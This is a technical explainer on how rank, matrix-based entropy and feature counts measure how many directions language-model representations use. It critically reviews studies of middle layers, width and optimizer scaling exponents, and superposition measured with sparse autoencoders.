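Representations can store the same number of bits but use different numbers of directions. The pet vector holds 2 bits in both layouts, but its soft rank is 2 in the square and 1 in the line. Converting ranks to bits requires a noise level, which Goldfeld and colleagues supplied by adding noise to their networks.

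Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, treat each direction as a noisy channel. If the signal along direction $i$ is Gaussian with variance $\lambda_i$, and independent Gaussian noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the vector carries

$$I = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\Big(1 + \frac{\lambda_i}{\sigma^2}\Big)$$

bits about the signal. The table applies this to three sets of eigenvalues, each with a total variance of 10.

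| Eigenvalues | Soft rank | Bits, noise variance 1 | Bits, noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 2.56 | 3.0 | 14.7 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 |

Reducing the noise raises the number of bits in the middle row about fivefold but leaves the soft rank unchanged. It also makes the weak directions matter more. When the noise variance is 0.01, the directions with a variance of 1 still vary far more than the noise, so the uneven spectrum carries nearly as many bits as the even one. The total then depends mostly on how many directions have more variance than the noise, which is closer to the ordinary rank than to the soft or hard rank. With no noise, the formula gives infinity, as it must for continuous vectors in a deterministic network.

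The formula assumes a Gaussian signal, so its result is an upper bound for non-Gaussian signals. With a noise variance of 0.01, it gives 6.7 bits for the square pet vector, which has only four states and so can't hold more than 2 bits.

Spieler and colleagues used the formula to explain a trade-off in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. They trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text and varied how complex each neuron was. With a fixed number of parameters, a network can have many simple neurons, which provide more directions, or fewer complex ones, each with less noise. The best design was between these extremes. When they quadrupled the number of parameters, it moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

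In the formula, the eigenvalues fall as a power of their rank, $\lambda_i \propto i^{-\beta}$, and the noise falls to a floor as neurons gain parameters. If $\beta$ is 1 and the strongest direction's signal equals the noise, that direction carries 0.5 bits, the tenth carries 0.07 and the hundredth 0.007, so adding neurons adds less and less information.

The predicted curves had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured losses. But Spieler and colleagues fitted both the formula's parameters and the scale that converts its bits into loss, so the correlation supports the shape of the curves rather than the absolute number of bits. The noise is also an assumption. It represents whatever part of a neuron's output is irrelevant to the task, and nobody can observe that part directly in a trained network.

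### Middle layers

If a layer's usefulness depends on how many directions its vectors use, the two should change together across the layers of a model. Skean and colleagues compared them in transformers and in Mamba, a model that carries a running state forward instead of using attention. To measure usefulness, they used each layer's vectors as summaries of texts in 32 tasks, including classifying texts, grouping them by topic and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

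The average gain of 16% is probably too large to be luck alone, although part of it comes from comparing the best of many middle layers with a single last layer. A more natural explanation is that the last layer prepares the prediction of the next token, which is a different task from summarising a text.

Skean and colleagues measured prompt entropy, the matrix-based entropy of the token vectors within one text. In Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, prompt entropy dipped in the middle layers. The dip deepened during training and was deeper in larger models. They interpret it as the model discarding noise and keeping useful information.

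The paper correlates its measures with task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M, but this is weaker evidence of a link to usefulness than it seems, because any quantity that peaks or dips halfway through the model will correlate with scores that do the same. Middle layers were also better in BERT and Mamba, which lacked a deep dip in entropy. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Mamba predicts the next token just as Pythia does, which complicates the paper's conclusion that this kind of training causes the dip. The evidence for that conclusion comes from images, where a model trained to predict the next patch had a dip and its best layers in the middle, while four models trained in other ways kept improving up to the last layers.

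A higher or lower rank isn't better in itself. Skean and colleagues treat low entropy in Pythia as useful compression, but they interpreted higher entropy in a version of Qwen 2.5 with extra mathematics training, compared with the original, as a sign that it preserves more context. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 both became less sensitive to small changes in spelling, yet one had higher prompt entropy than the original model and the other had lower.

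A dip in entropy can also come from a single token. If 100 tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the soft rank of their Gram matrix is 100. Making one vector 100 times longer lowers the soft rank to 1.1, although the vectors are still perpendicular. This matters in practice because some tokens in language models attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) cites work by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues that connects these "attention sinks" to the compression in middle layers.

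Prompt entropy dips in the middle layers, while intrinsic dimension peaks there. Both can happen because prompt entropy compares the tokens of one text, while studies of intrinsic dimension often compare the last tokens of many different texts. A middle layer can draw the tokens of each text together and still keep the texts apart in many ways. Intrinsic dimension also depends on ratios of distances between neighbours, so one very long vector has little effect on it.

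### Adding the label

None of these measures depends on the task. A layer whose vectors are spread evenly according to the weather in a photograph gets the same rank as one whose vectors are spread evenly according to the animal. InfoRidge, a method from Chang, Deng and Chen, accounts for the task by including the correct next token in the matrix-based entropy calculation.

They take the hidden vector at the last token of each of $N$ texts, scale it to a length of 1, and compute a similarity for every pair of texts:

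$$G_{ij} = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z_i - z_j \rVert^2\Big).$$

They make a second table in the same way from the vectors that the model's embedding table assigns to the correct next tokens. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry gives a joint table, in which two texts are similar only if both their hidden vectors and their next tokens are similar. After scaling each table so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, they compute the three entropies and combine them:

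$$I(Z;Y) = H(Z) + H(Y) - H(Z,Y).$$

Suppose there are four photographs, two of cats and two of dogs, and every similarity is either 0 or 1. If the layer groups the cats together and the dogs together, its table has two equal eigenvalues and an entropy of 1 bit. The label table and the joint table are identical to it, so the result is 1 + 1 − 1, or 1 bit. If the layer instead puts one cat and one dog in each group, its table still has two equal eigenvalues, but no two photographs are similar in the joint table. The joint entropy is then 2 bits, and the result is 1 + 1 − 2, or 0 bits. The two layers have the same spectrum, so only the comparison with the labels distinguishes them.

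Chang and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters. The estimate usually rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle or upper-middle ones and then fell. In one task, GPT-2 Small had to continue number sequences that have a fixed step and wrap around at 13. The inputs also contained random digits, and the test included sequences that wrap around at other values. The table shows the estimate for each layer and the model's accuracy when it answers directly from that layer.

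| Layer | Estimate | Accuracy, familiar sequences | Accuracy, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that layers up to the peak hold general information and that the last layers specialise in memorised patterns. The fall in accuracy on new kinds of sequence, from 56.9% to 50.0%, fits this, as does an experiment in which they froze the weights and learned only one multiplier for each layer's contribution. Training these multipliers on new kinds of sequence gave the last layers less weight than training on familiar sequences did. It raised accuracy on the new kinds from 39% to 65% but lowered accuracy on familiar sequences from 100% to 72%.

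The estimate of 0.019 at layer 12 can't be right as an amount of information. The familiar sequences have 13 equally likely answers, and the model answers correctly 93% of the time from this layer, so the layer must carry about 3 bits about the answer. A likely reason for the low estimate is that the last layer's vectors all point in nearly the same direction. The formula above gives two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 a similarity of 0.99, so the method treats them as almost the same vector, even if the output weights separate them easily. Other similarity formulas gave the same overall curve, which rules out some artefacts, but they may have this same problem. InfoRidge is therefore better at showing how closely the layout of the vectors matches the layout of the labels than at counting bits.

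### Whether rank predicts performance

Rank could be used to predict which models perform well without testing them on tasks. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 models to test whether this works in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings, and widths of 64 to 768. They also differed in batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update), learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and amount of training text.

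The main measurements are of the model's output matrix (also called the unembedding matrix). Its weights are a fixed part of the model, so its rank measures something different from the rank of the hidden vectors. Kulkarni and colleagues used the singular-value version of soft rank, expressed as a share of the highest possible value.

Across the 108 models, this rank had a correlation of −0.70 with the loss, so models with a higher rank tended to predict text better. Controlling for the training settings reduced the correlation to −0.13. Larger batches and stronger weight decay raised the rank, whether or not they lowered the loss. Some models with 28 million parameters had nearly the same loss but ranks as different as 40% and 80%.

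The loss of small Pythia models gets worse late in training, which earlier studies attributed to low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained a 14-million-parameter model with almost the same design as the smallest Pythia, and its loss did not get worse, even with settings that greatly lowered its rank. Low rank alone therefore doesn't cause the problem. Very low rank did make some of the smallest models lose much more accuracy than others when stored at lower precision, even though their loss was good.

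A smaller test measured the rank of hidden vectors, using the last token's vector at the last layer. This rank had a correlation of +0.77 with the loss, so models with a higher rank tended to predict text worse. Controlling for all the training settings reduced the correlation to −0.12. The rank of the output weights had the opposite sign, so a finding about those weights can't be assumed to hold for hidden vectors. Neither the rank of the output weights nor that of the hidden vectors usefully improved predictions of loss from model size, computation and training text. But the test covered only the last layer of small models, so it doesn't show whether rank in the middle layers, where Skean and colleagues found the largest changes, would do better.

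Controlling for training settings can also hide a real effect. If a larger batch lowers the loss by raising the rank, then holding the batch size constant removes the effect being measured. Among the 18 largest models, the correlation between the rank of the output weights and the loss was still −0.48 after the controls, though Kulkarni and colleagues caution against firm conclusions from so few models.

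Changing the rank directly is a better test of cause and effect. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) reports on language models trained with a limit on their effective hidden dimension. After 5 billion training tokens, the average benchmark score was 40.1 with a limit of 32, 46.6 with 128 and 48.3 with 1,024. Having too few available directions clearly hurt performance, but raising the limit from 128 to 1,024 added only 1.7 points. The limit sets how many directions a model can use, while soft and hard rank measure how evenly it spreads its variance over them. A model with 1,024 available directions may therefore still have a low rank and perform well.

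## How the number of used directions grows with width

A wider layer has more directions available, but it may leave many of them almost unused. To find out, researchers train the same network at several widths, measure the rank at each one, and fit a power law:

$$R(D) = c\,D^{\beta}.$$

Here $D$ is the width, $R$ is the soft or hard rank, and $c$ is a constant. On logarithmic axes, the equation plots as a straight line with slope $\beta$. Dividing both sides by $D$ gives the share of the width in use, $c\,D^{\beta-1}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the share is the same at every width. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a layer four times as wide uses only twice as many directions, so a layer that used 50 directions out of 500 (10%) would use 100 out of 2,000 (5%).

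### Widening the feed-forward layers

In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models of three sizes from scratch on C4. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward block, which expands a token's vector into a longer list, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks the list back. They kept the token's vector at 512 or 768 numbers and tried eight widths for the list, from 1 to 8 times the vector's length. They measured the ranks on this list just after the non-linear function, so the ranks describe a vector inside the layer, not the one passed between layers.

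The table gives the fitted exponents with their 95% margins. $R^2$ is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line and 0 if the line explains none of their variation.

| Model | Soft-rank exponent | $R^2$ | Hard-rank exponent | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.45 ± 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 130M | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.60 ± 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 250M | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.41 ± 0.67 | 0.27 |

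In the 250M model, widening the hidden vector from 768 to 6,144 numbers raised the soft rank from 221 to 1,777, which is 29% of the width in both cases. The hard rank rose from 20 to 80, so its share of the width halved from 2.6% to 1.3%.

Jha and Reagen conclude that added width fills weak directions first. Suppose one direction has half the variance and 500 equally weak directions share the rest. Splitting each weak direction into two raises the soft rank from 45 to 63 but leaves the hard rank at 4.

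The hard-rank exponents are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. All three margins include 1, which would mean no shrinking, and two include 0. In the 70M model, the hard rank was 11 at both the narrowest setting and six times that width, then 48 at seven times, so all of the growth comes from the two widest runs. Comparing the two ranks within each run is more convincing. In all three models, the soft rank was about 10 times the hard rank at the narrowest setting, and 19 to 33 times at every setting at least four times as wide.

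Some of this gap would appear in any spectrum that falls off smoothly. Jha and Reagen report that in LLaMA models the eigenvalues fall roughly as a power of their position in the list, with an exponent of 1.1 to 1.3. If the exponent were 1.2 at every width, going from 768 to 3,072 directions would raise the soft rank from 62 to 102 and the hard rank from 13 to 15. In the 130M model, the soft rank actually rose from 135 to 582 and the hard rank from 14 to 25. So widening flattened the weak end of the spectrum as well as extending the curve.

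Weak directions may still be useful, and a flat hard rank doesn't mean that extra width has stopped helping. Jha and Reagen combine the two ranks into one score, find that it gains less per added unit of width beyond about 2.67 to 4 times the token's width, and suggest using further parameters elsewhere, for example to add depth. But the 70M model's perplexity fell from 38.6 to 31.1 between the narrowest setting and six times that width, while its hard rank was 11 at both. (Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy in nats per token, so lower is better.) The wider model also had more parameters, and only a comparison at equal parameter counts could show whether adding depth would have helped more.

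Hard rank works better as a warning that a model is training badly. Transformers rescale their vectors in each layer, and in one experiment Jha and Reagen moved this step from before each block to after it. With a feed-forward layer 2.67 times as wide as the token vector, the 250M model's hard rank then fell to less than a thousandth of the feed-forward width, and its perplexity was 1,428. Normalising the feed-forward weights prevented this and reduced perplexity to 25.1.

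### The optimizer changes the exponent

Moving the rescaling step also changed the exponents of the models that trained properly, which suggests width alone doesn't determine them. A follow-up by Jha and Reagen, *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, held the architecture fixed and changed the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the change to each weight separately. Muon treats a weight matrix as a whole and makes the change about equally strong in every direction. NorMuon adds a normalisation for each neuron, and Dion resembles Muon but limits each change to a fraction of the available directions.

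They trained GPT-2-style models with a base size of 160 million parameters on 3.15 billion tokens, again at eight feed-forward widths. They split the vocabulary by frequency into three groups that each cover about a third of the text. The common group contains 30 tokens, the middle group 1,215, and the rare group 49,059.

| Optimizer | Hard rank, common | Hard rank, middle | Hard rank, rare | Soft rank, rare |
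|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Muon | 0.59 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| NorMuon | 0.43 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Dion, 1/2 of directions | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Dion, 1/16 of directions | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

As layers got wider, those trained with AdamW spread their variance on rare tokens over a smaller share of their directions, while with Muon the share stayed about constant. Results with Dion suggest that this difference depends on how many directions each update covers. Cutting the fraction of directions in each Dion update from a half to a sixteenth lowered the hard-rank exponent from 0.88 to 0.40, close to AdamW's.

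Each of these runs used a single random seed. Based on the quality of the fits, the margins of error are about ±0.3 on AdamW's exponent of 0.44 and ±0.5 on Muon's 1.02, so these two exponents alone would be fairly weak evidence of a difference. Two other results make the difference much more credible. Across three learning rates for each optimizer, Muon's lowest exponent was 0.80 and AdamW's highest reliable one was 0.44. In models with a base size of 350 million parameters, trained at four widths, the exponents were 1.13 for Muon and 0.39 for AdamW.

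The exact exponents are less reliable than their ordering. When Jha and Reagen fitted each layer separately, the median exponent on rare tokens was 0.75 with Muon and 0.40 with AdamW, so a typical layer's hard rank grew more slowly than its width even with Muon. The exponents also depend on architecture. Using 6 attention heads instead of 12, with the same number of parameters, raised AdamW's exponent by 0.31.

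### Equal loss with different ranks

Muon also gave lower perplexity than AdamW, so its higher exponent might just reflect better training. To test this, Jha and Reagen trained AdamW for twice as many steps, which brought its perplexity close to that of the most restricted version of Dion (30.5 versus 30.7 at the base width). But the hard-rank exponent over all tokens was 0.03 for AdamW and 0.50 for Dion.

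AdamW's exponent had been 0.29 after the shorter training, so it fell as the models improved. In the longer runs, the widest model's hard rank on rare tokens peaked at 394 around step 4,000 and ended at 246, while a model half as wide ended at 365. The wider model predicted text better despite its lower hard rank, with a perplexity of 28.3 against 30.5.

The result also depends on where in the layer the measurement takes place. The table compares hard ranks just before and just after the non-linear function in the 350M models, whose feed-forward width is 4,096.

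| Optimizer | Perplexity | Hard rank before | Hard rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 28.4 | 28 | 547 |
| Dion, 1/16 | 24.9 | 85 | 799 |
| Dion, 1/2 | 23.3 | 148 | 989 |
| Muon | 23.0 | 165 | 864 |
| NorMuon | 22.8 | 177 | 811 |

Before the non-linear function is applied, the list is a linear map of a token vector with 1,024 numbers, so it can vary along at most 1,024 directions, however wide it is. Any further directions must come from the function. Ordering the five optimizers by their ranks before the function gives the same order as their perplexities, but ordering them by their ranks after it does not. With only five models, the match could be a coincidence, and it may not hold for other architectures.

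These results greatly limit what we can infer about efficiency from rank. Besides the effects of batch size and weight decay that Kulkarni and colleagues found, the choice of optimizer can more than double the exponent itself. A rank exponent therefore depends on both the architecture and the training method, so researchers cannot measure it in small models and apply it to a large one trained differently.

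*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) uses a simple model to help explain how networks with the same rank can have different losses. In the model, a task consists of perpendicular components of different strengths, and a network's error is the total strength of the components it has not learned. If the strengths are 8, 4, 2 and 1, a network that has learned the first two has an error of 3, and one that has learned the last two has an error of 12, although both have learned two components.

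Wang extends this to scaling. Suppose the strength of the $j$-th strongest component falls as $j^{-1.6}$, and a network has learned $N$ components, including the strongest $N^{0.25}$ without a gap. Its error can then fall as $N$ to the power of −0.15, −0.40 or anything in between, depending on which other components it has learned. A count of directions does not show which ones those are. Wang also cites Volkova and colleagues, who predicted losses more reliably by assuming that all optimizers share the same loss exponents and differ only in how efficiently they use resources. If that assumption is right, the large differences in rank exponents between optimizers do not correspond to differences in their loss exponents.

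### Compressors with up to 90 billion parameters

The feed-forward experiments stop at a few hundred million parameters. *When Less is More* (2026) reports ranks for much larger language models, trained to compress text. Each compressor turns 256 tokens into 4, 16 or 64 memory vectors, and a second model tries to rebuild the text from them. Width here means the number of dimensions in the model's ordinary hidden vectors.

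| Compressor | Width | Soft rank | Share of width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 857 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,048 | 1,033 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2,560 | 1,067 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 1,134 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5,120 | 1,169 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 975 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,072 | 1,073 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 4,096 | 1,149 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8,192 | 1,194 | 0.15 |

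Each share is the published rank divided by the width. The paper lists the smallest model's share as 0.8455, but 856.8 divided by 1,024 is 0.837. The other eight listed shares are correct to within 0.001.

From the smallest model to the largest, the rank grew with an exponent of 0.19 in the Qwen3 family and 0.15 in the Llama family. The soft-rank exponents in the feed-forward layers were close to 1. The difference suggests a far steeper loss of efficiency here, but the comparison is imperfect because these ranks use singular values instead of covariance eigenvalues, which makes them higher, and the models also differ in depth and original training.

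A more serious problem is that *When Less is More* describes computing the rank of a stack of memory vectors but does not give the number of vectors, which the rank cannot exceed. All nine ranks are below 1,200 and rise more and more slowly with width, as they would if the stack held slightly more than 1,200 vectors. For comparison, 1,250 random vectors with no structure would have a rank of roughly 870 at a width of 1,024 and 1,210 at a width of 5,120, close to the reported ranks of 857 and 1,169.

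This match doesn't prove that the stack was so small, but because of it we can't tell from the table whether the limit is in the compressors or in the sample. Repeating the measurement with ten times as many vectors would settle the question with little effort. Until then, the fall from 0.84 to 0.23 is weak evidence that larger models waste their width.

*When Less is More* reports that its largest compressors were less faithful to the text. They tended to replace unusual facts with more familiar ones, such as turning a white strawberry into a red one. The paper proposes that a higher rank spreads the source's details over too many directions, but this explanation fits the results across model sizes poorly. With 16 memory vectors per segment, accuracy on questions about such facts stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B, while the rank rose by a third. Accuracy then dropped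 to 0.67 in Qwen3-32B, whose rank was only 3% higher.

In one training run of Qwen3-0.6B, rank and accuracy had a correlation of −0.93 after rank peaked. This is only weak evidence that one affects the other, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be strongly correlated.

Removing directions tests the explanation more directly. In Qwen3-8B, a mild cut that mostly removed the weakest directions raised accuracy on one set of these questions from 89.3% to 91.0%, but the next cut, to the 75% setting, lowered it to 78.0%. So a few of the weak directions seem to lower accuracy slightly, but many of the others hold details that the second model needs. The drop is much larger than the gain, which is another reason not to treat a long tail of weak directions as waste.

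### What a narrow vector costs in prediction

Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, calculate something rank doesn't measure: how much worse a very simple language model predicts because its vectors are too narrow. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone. With a vocabulary of $d$ tokens, a full table of predictions needs $d^2$ numbers. Enoch and Dohmatob instead give each token a fixed random vector of width $N$ and train only a linear map from this vector to the predictions, which takes $N \times d$ numbers.

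They measure the excess squared error compared with the full table. If there is plenty of training text, the excess is close to

$$A\,N\,\nu, \qquad\text{where } \nu \text{ solves}\qquad N = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{p_i}{p_i+\nu}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the frequency of token $i$. $A$ is how much the full table reduces the error compared with making no prediction, so $N\nu$ is the share of this reduction that the narrow model loses.

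Each term in the sum lies between 0 and 1 and gives the share of one token's predictions that the model can fit. The terms must add up to $N$, so the model in effect has $N$ slots to divide among $d$ tokens. A token with frequency $\nu$ gets half a slot, more common tokens get nearly a whole one, and rare tokens get very little.

In natural text, a token's frequency is roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, where $i$ is its frequency rank. Enoch and Dohmatob measured an $\alpha$ of 0.935 in WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles, and 0.944 in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The table shows the solution for 50,000 tokens with $\alpha = 1$.

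| Width | Share of the full table's saving lost |
|---|---|
| 256 | 64% |
| 1,024 | 49% |
| 4,096 | 34% |
| 16,384 | 17% |

Each fourfold increase in width recovers about 15 percentage points, so each added dimension helps less than the one before. At a width of 1,024, the most common token gets 99% of a slot, the 182nd most common gets half, and the 10,000th most common gets about 2%.

Enoch and Dohmatob also derive simpler formulas for extremely large vocabularies, but these are inaccurate at realistic sizes. For an $\alpha$ of 1, the simple formula gives a 50% loss of the saving when the width equals the square root of the vocabulary size. With 50,000 tokens, that width is 224, and the full equation gives a 65% loss. In experiments on samples of both datasets, the measured errors closely followed the predicted curves.

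These percentages don't carry over to real language models, which learn their vectors and use much more context than one token. Learned vectors should need less width than random ones for the same accuracy, because training can place tokens with similar continuations close together.

The dependence on frequency probably does carry over, and it affects how to interpret a rank. Variance is an average over all tokens, so a direction that matters only for a token that appears once in 10,000 has little variance, even if the model can't predict what follows that token without it. Such a direction adds almost nothing to hard rank and only a little to soft rank. If wider layers use their added directions mostly for rare tokens, the share of strong directions should fall in a model that uses its width well.

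## Counting features that share dimensions

The rank of a layer's hidden vectors cannot exceed their width, because a space of 512 dimensions has only 512 perpendicular directions. A network may still represent more than 512 features, meaning properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog", by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, which means that reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

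A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the example of rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular, so rotating them back separates the features completely.

### Five features in two neurons

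Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial features, so they knew exactly what the hidden vectors had to represent. The input $x$ is a list of feature values. Each value is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a shorter vector $h$ and tries to rebuild it:

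$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the network uses the same column to read the feature back. Training minimises the average of $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. With five features of different importance and two neurons, the result depends on how sparse the features are.

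| Sparsity | Features kept | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | Perpendicular |
| 80% | 4 | Two pairs, each pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | 5 | Pentagon |

Without the ReLU, the network would keep only the two most important features at any sparsity. Elhage and colleagues explain this by splitting a linear network's loss into two parts:

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j (W_i\cdot W_j)^2.$$

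The first part of the loss falls when the network represents more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. In a linear network, representing an extra feature never lowers the first part by more than the resulting overlap raises the second. With a ReLU, some overlap adds nothing to the loss. When a single feature is active, any feature whose direction points away from it gets a negative output, which the ReLU changes to the correct value, zero.

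The pentagon shows how this works and when it fails. If all five directions have length 1 and only the first feature is active, at a value of 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative ones. A bias can remove the two readings of 0.31, and making the directions 20% longer restores the first reading to 1. (Values below 1 now come out too low: 0.5 becomes 0.28.)

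However, if the first and third features are both active with a value of 1, both read as 0, and the second feature, which lies between them, reads as 0.45. Sparsity makes such mistakes rare. At 90% sparsity, two or more of the five features are active in only 8% of inputs, compared with 81% at 50% sparsity.

Shi and colleagues calculate the trade-off for two on/off features that share one neuron in opposite directions. If each is active with probability $p$, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, because the readings are wrong only when both are active. Storing one feature and reading the other as zero gives an error of $p$. At $p = 0.05$, sharing cuts the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Like usable information, this gain depends on the method used to read the features. The best linear method explains only half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

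### How many features can share a vector

Elhage and colleagues also calculate what share of a dimension each feature gets:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a direction to itself gets 1, a feature in an opposite pair gets 1/2, and each corner of the pentagon gets 2/5. These shares can never add up to more than the width. They describe how features divide the space, but not how accurately anyone can read them.

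*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the width of the hidden vector, even if a single linear map has to read every feature, provided that few are active at once. The required width depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. Doubling the number active roughly quadruples the width that a linear map needs, but only about doubles the width needed by a method that searches for the fewest features that explain each vector.

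A high count of features per dimension therefore doesn't measure the share of a fixed capacity in use. To make such counts comparable, Shi and colleagues propose a packing degree, which is the number of features per dimension that one reader can recover, given a stated type of reader, permitted error and distribution of inputs. In the example of two features in one neuron, the packing degree is 2 for a ReLU reader and 0 for a linear one if the permitted error is small.

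### Sparse autoencoders

Computing the packing degree requires a list of the features, which researchers don't have for a real network. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that exact measurements of superposition are possible only in toy models for this reason. Elsewhere, researchers estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the first one's hidden vectors:

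$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b), \qquad h' = \sum_{i=1}^{D} z_i d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ form a dictionary, usually several times larger than the width of $h$, and the activation $z_i$ is the amount of direction $i$ in the vector. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-h'\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

A dictionary with more directions than the vectors have dimensions can rebuild each vector in infinitely many ways. The penalty, whose strength is $\lambda$, favours those with low total activation, which usually means few active directions. If the network builds each vector by adding a few features, the dictionary with the lowest loss may consist of those features, but the loss does not guarantee this.

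### From activation shares to effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, turn the autoencoder's activations into a count. They run many inputs through the network, add up each dictionary feature's activations, and divide by the total for all features to get a share $p_i$. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and dividing it by the width $N$ gives their measure of superposition:

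$$H = -\sum_i p_i\ln p_i, \qquad F = e^{H}, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}.$$

Suppose three features have total activations of 200, 100 and 100. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so the entropy is 1.04 nats and $F$ is 2.83. In a layer with two neurons, $\psi$ is 1.41. $F$ would be 3 if the three features were equally active, but a feature that is rarely or weakly active adds less than one to the count.

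The formula for $F$ is the same as for soft rank, but with activation shares instead of eigenvalue shares. Soft rank cannot exceed the width, whereas $F$ can go up to the size of the dictionary.

### Tests on small networks

Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on 100 toy models that compress 20 features into 5 neurons, with sparsities from 0.1% to 99.9%. They computed reference values from each model's weights, then trained an autoencoder with 40 dictionary features on the hidden vectors and computed the measure from its activations alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the measure can rank toy models by superposition, but little evidence that its absolute counts are accurate, since estimates that were always twice the reference value would have a correlation of 1.

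Bereska and colleagues also checked whether the count keeps growing as the autoencoder's dictionary gets larger. They trained a network with 64 hidden units to tell whether certain groups of four bits contain an odd number of ones, and varied the dictionary size from 32 to 1,024 features. With a penalty strength of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off, though at 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. At 0.01, the count rose with every increase in dictionary size. They attribute this rise to feature splitting, in which the autoencoder replaces one feature with several narrower ones.

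A stronger penalty doesn't always prevent splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly built dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower loss than the best two-feature dictionary for every penalty strength up to about 7. A plateau therefore shows that a count is stable under one penalty, and the choice of penalty still needs justification.

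The most convincing evidence for the absolute count comes from two algorithmic tasks, reversing and sorting short sequences. Bereska and colleagues used Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into transformer weights, and also trained transformers from scratch. They found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. The compiled reversal model had 45 dimensions, so it held about 0.3 features per dimension. As they compressed it, the ratio rose towards 1. Further compression reduced the number of features and then destroyed performance, but the ratio never rose above 1.

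They attribute this to the tasks using most of their features on every input, which would make overlapping directions interfere all the time. This explanation fits the toy model, but they didn't test it by varying the sparsity of the tasks. The count matches the point where performance fails, which suggests that $F$ is connected to the dimensions the network needs.

The feature count also fell sharply in a network that learned to add numbers modulo 53. The network first memorised its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, began to solve new ones, a pattern called grokking. The count fell when the network began to generalise, which suggests that a compact rule replaced many memorised cases. The experiment used a single random seed, so it needs repeating with other seeds to confirm the timing.

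### Two counts for one layer of Pythia-70M

The largest language model that Bereska and colleagues measured is Pythia-70M, whose hidden vectors have 512 numbers. They applied existing autoencoders with 32,768 dictionary features to 20,000 text samples. The feature count was highest in the feed-forward block of layer 1 and lowest in the attention outputs. It rose and fell through the layers much as intrinsic dimension does.

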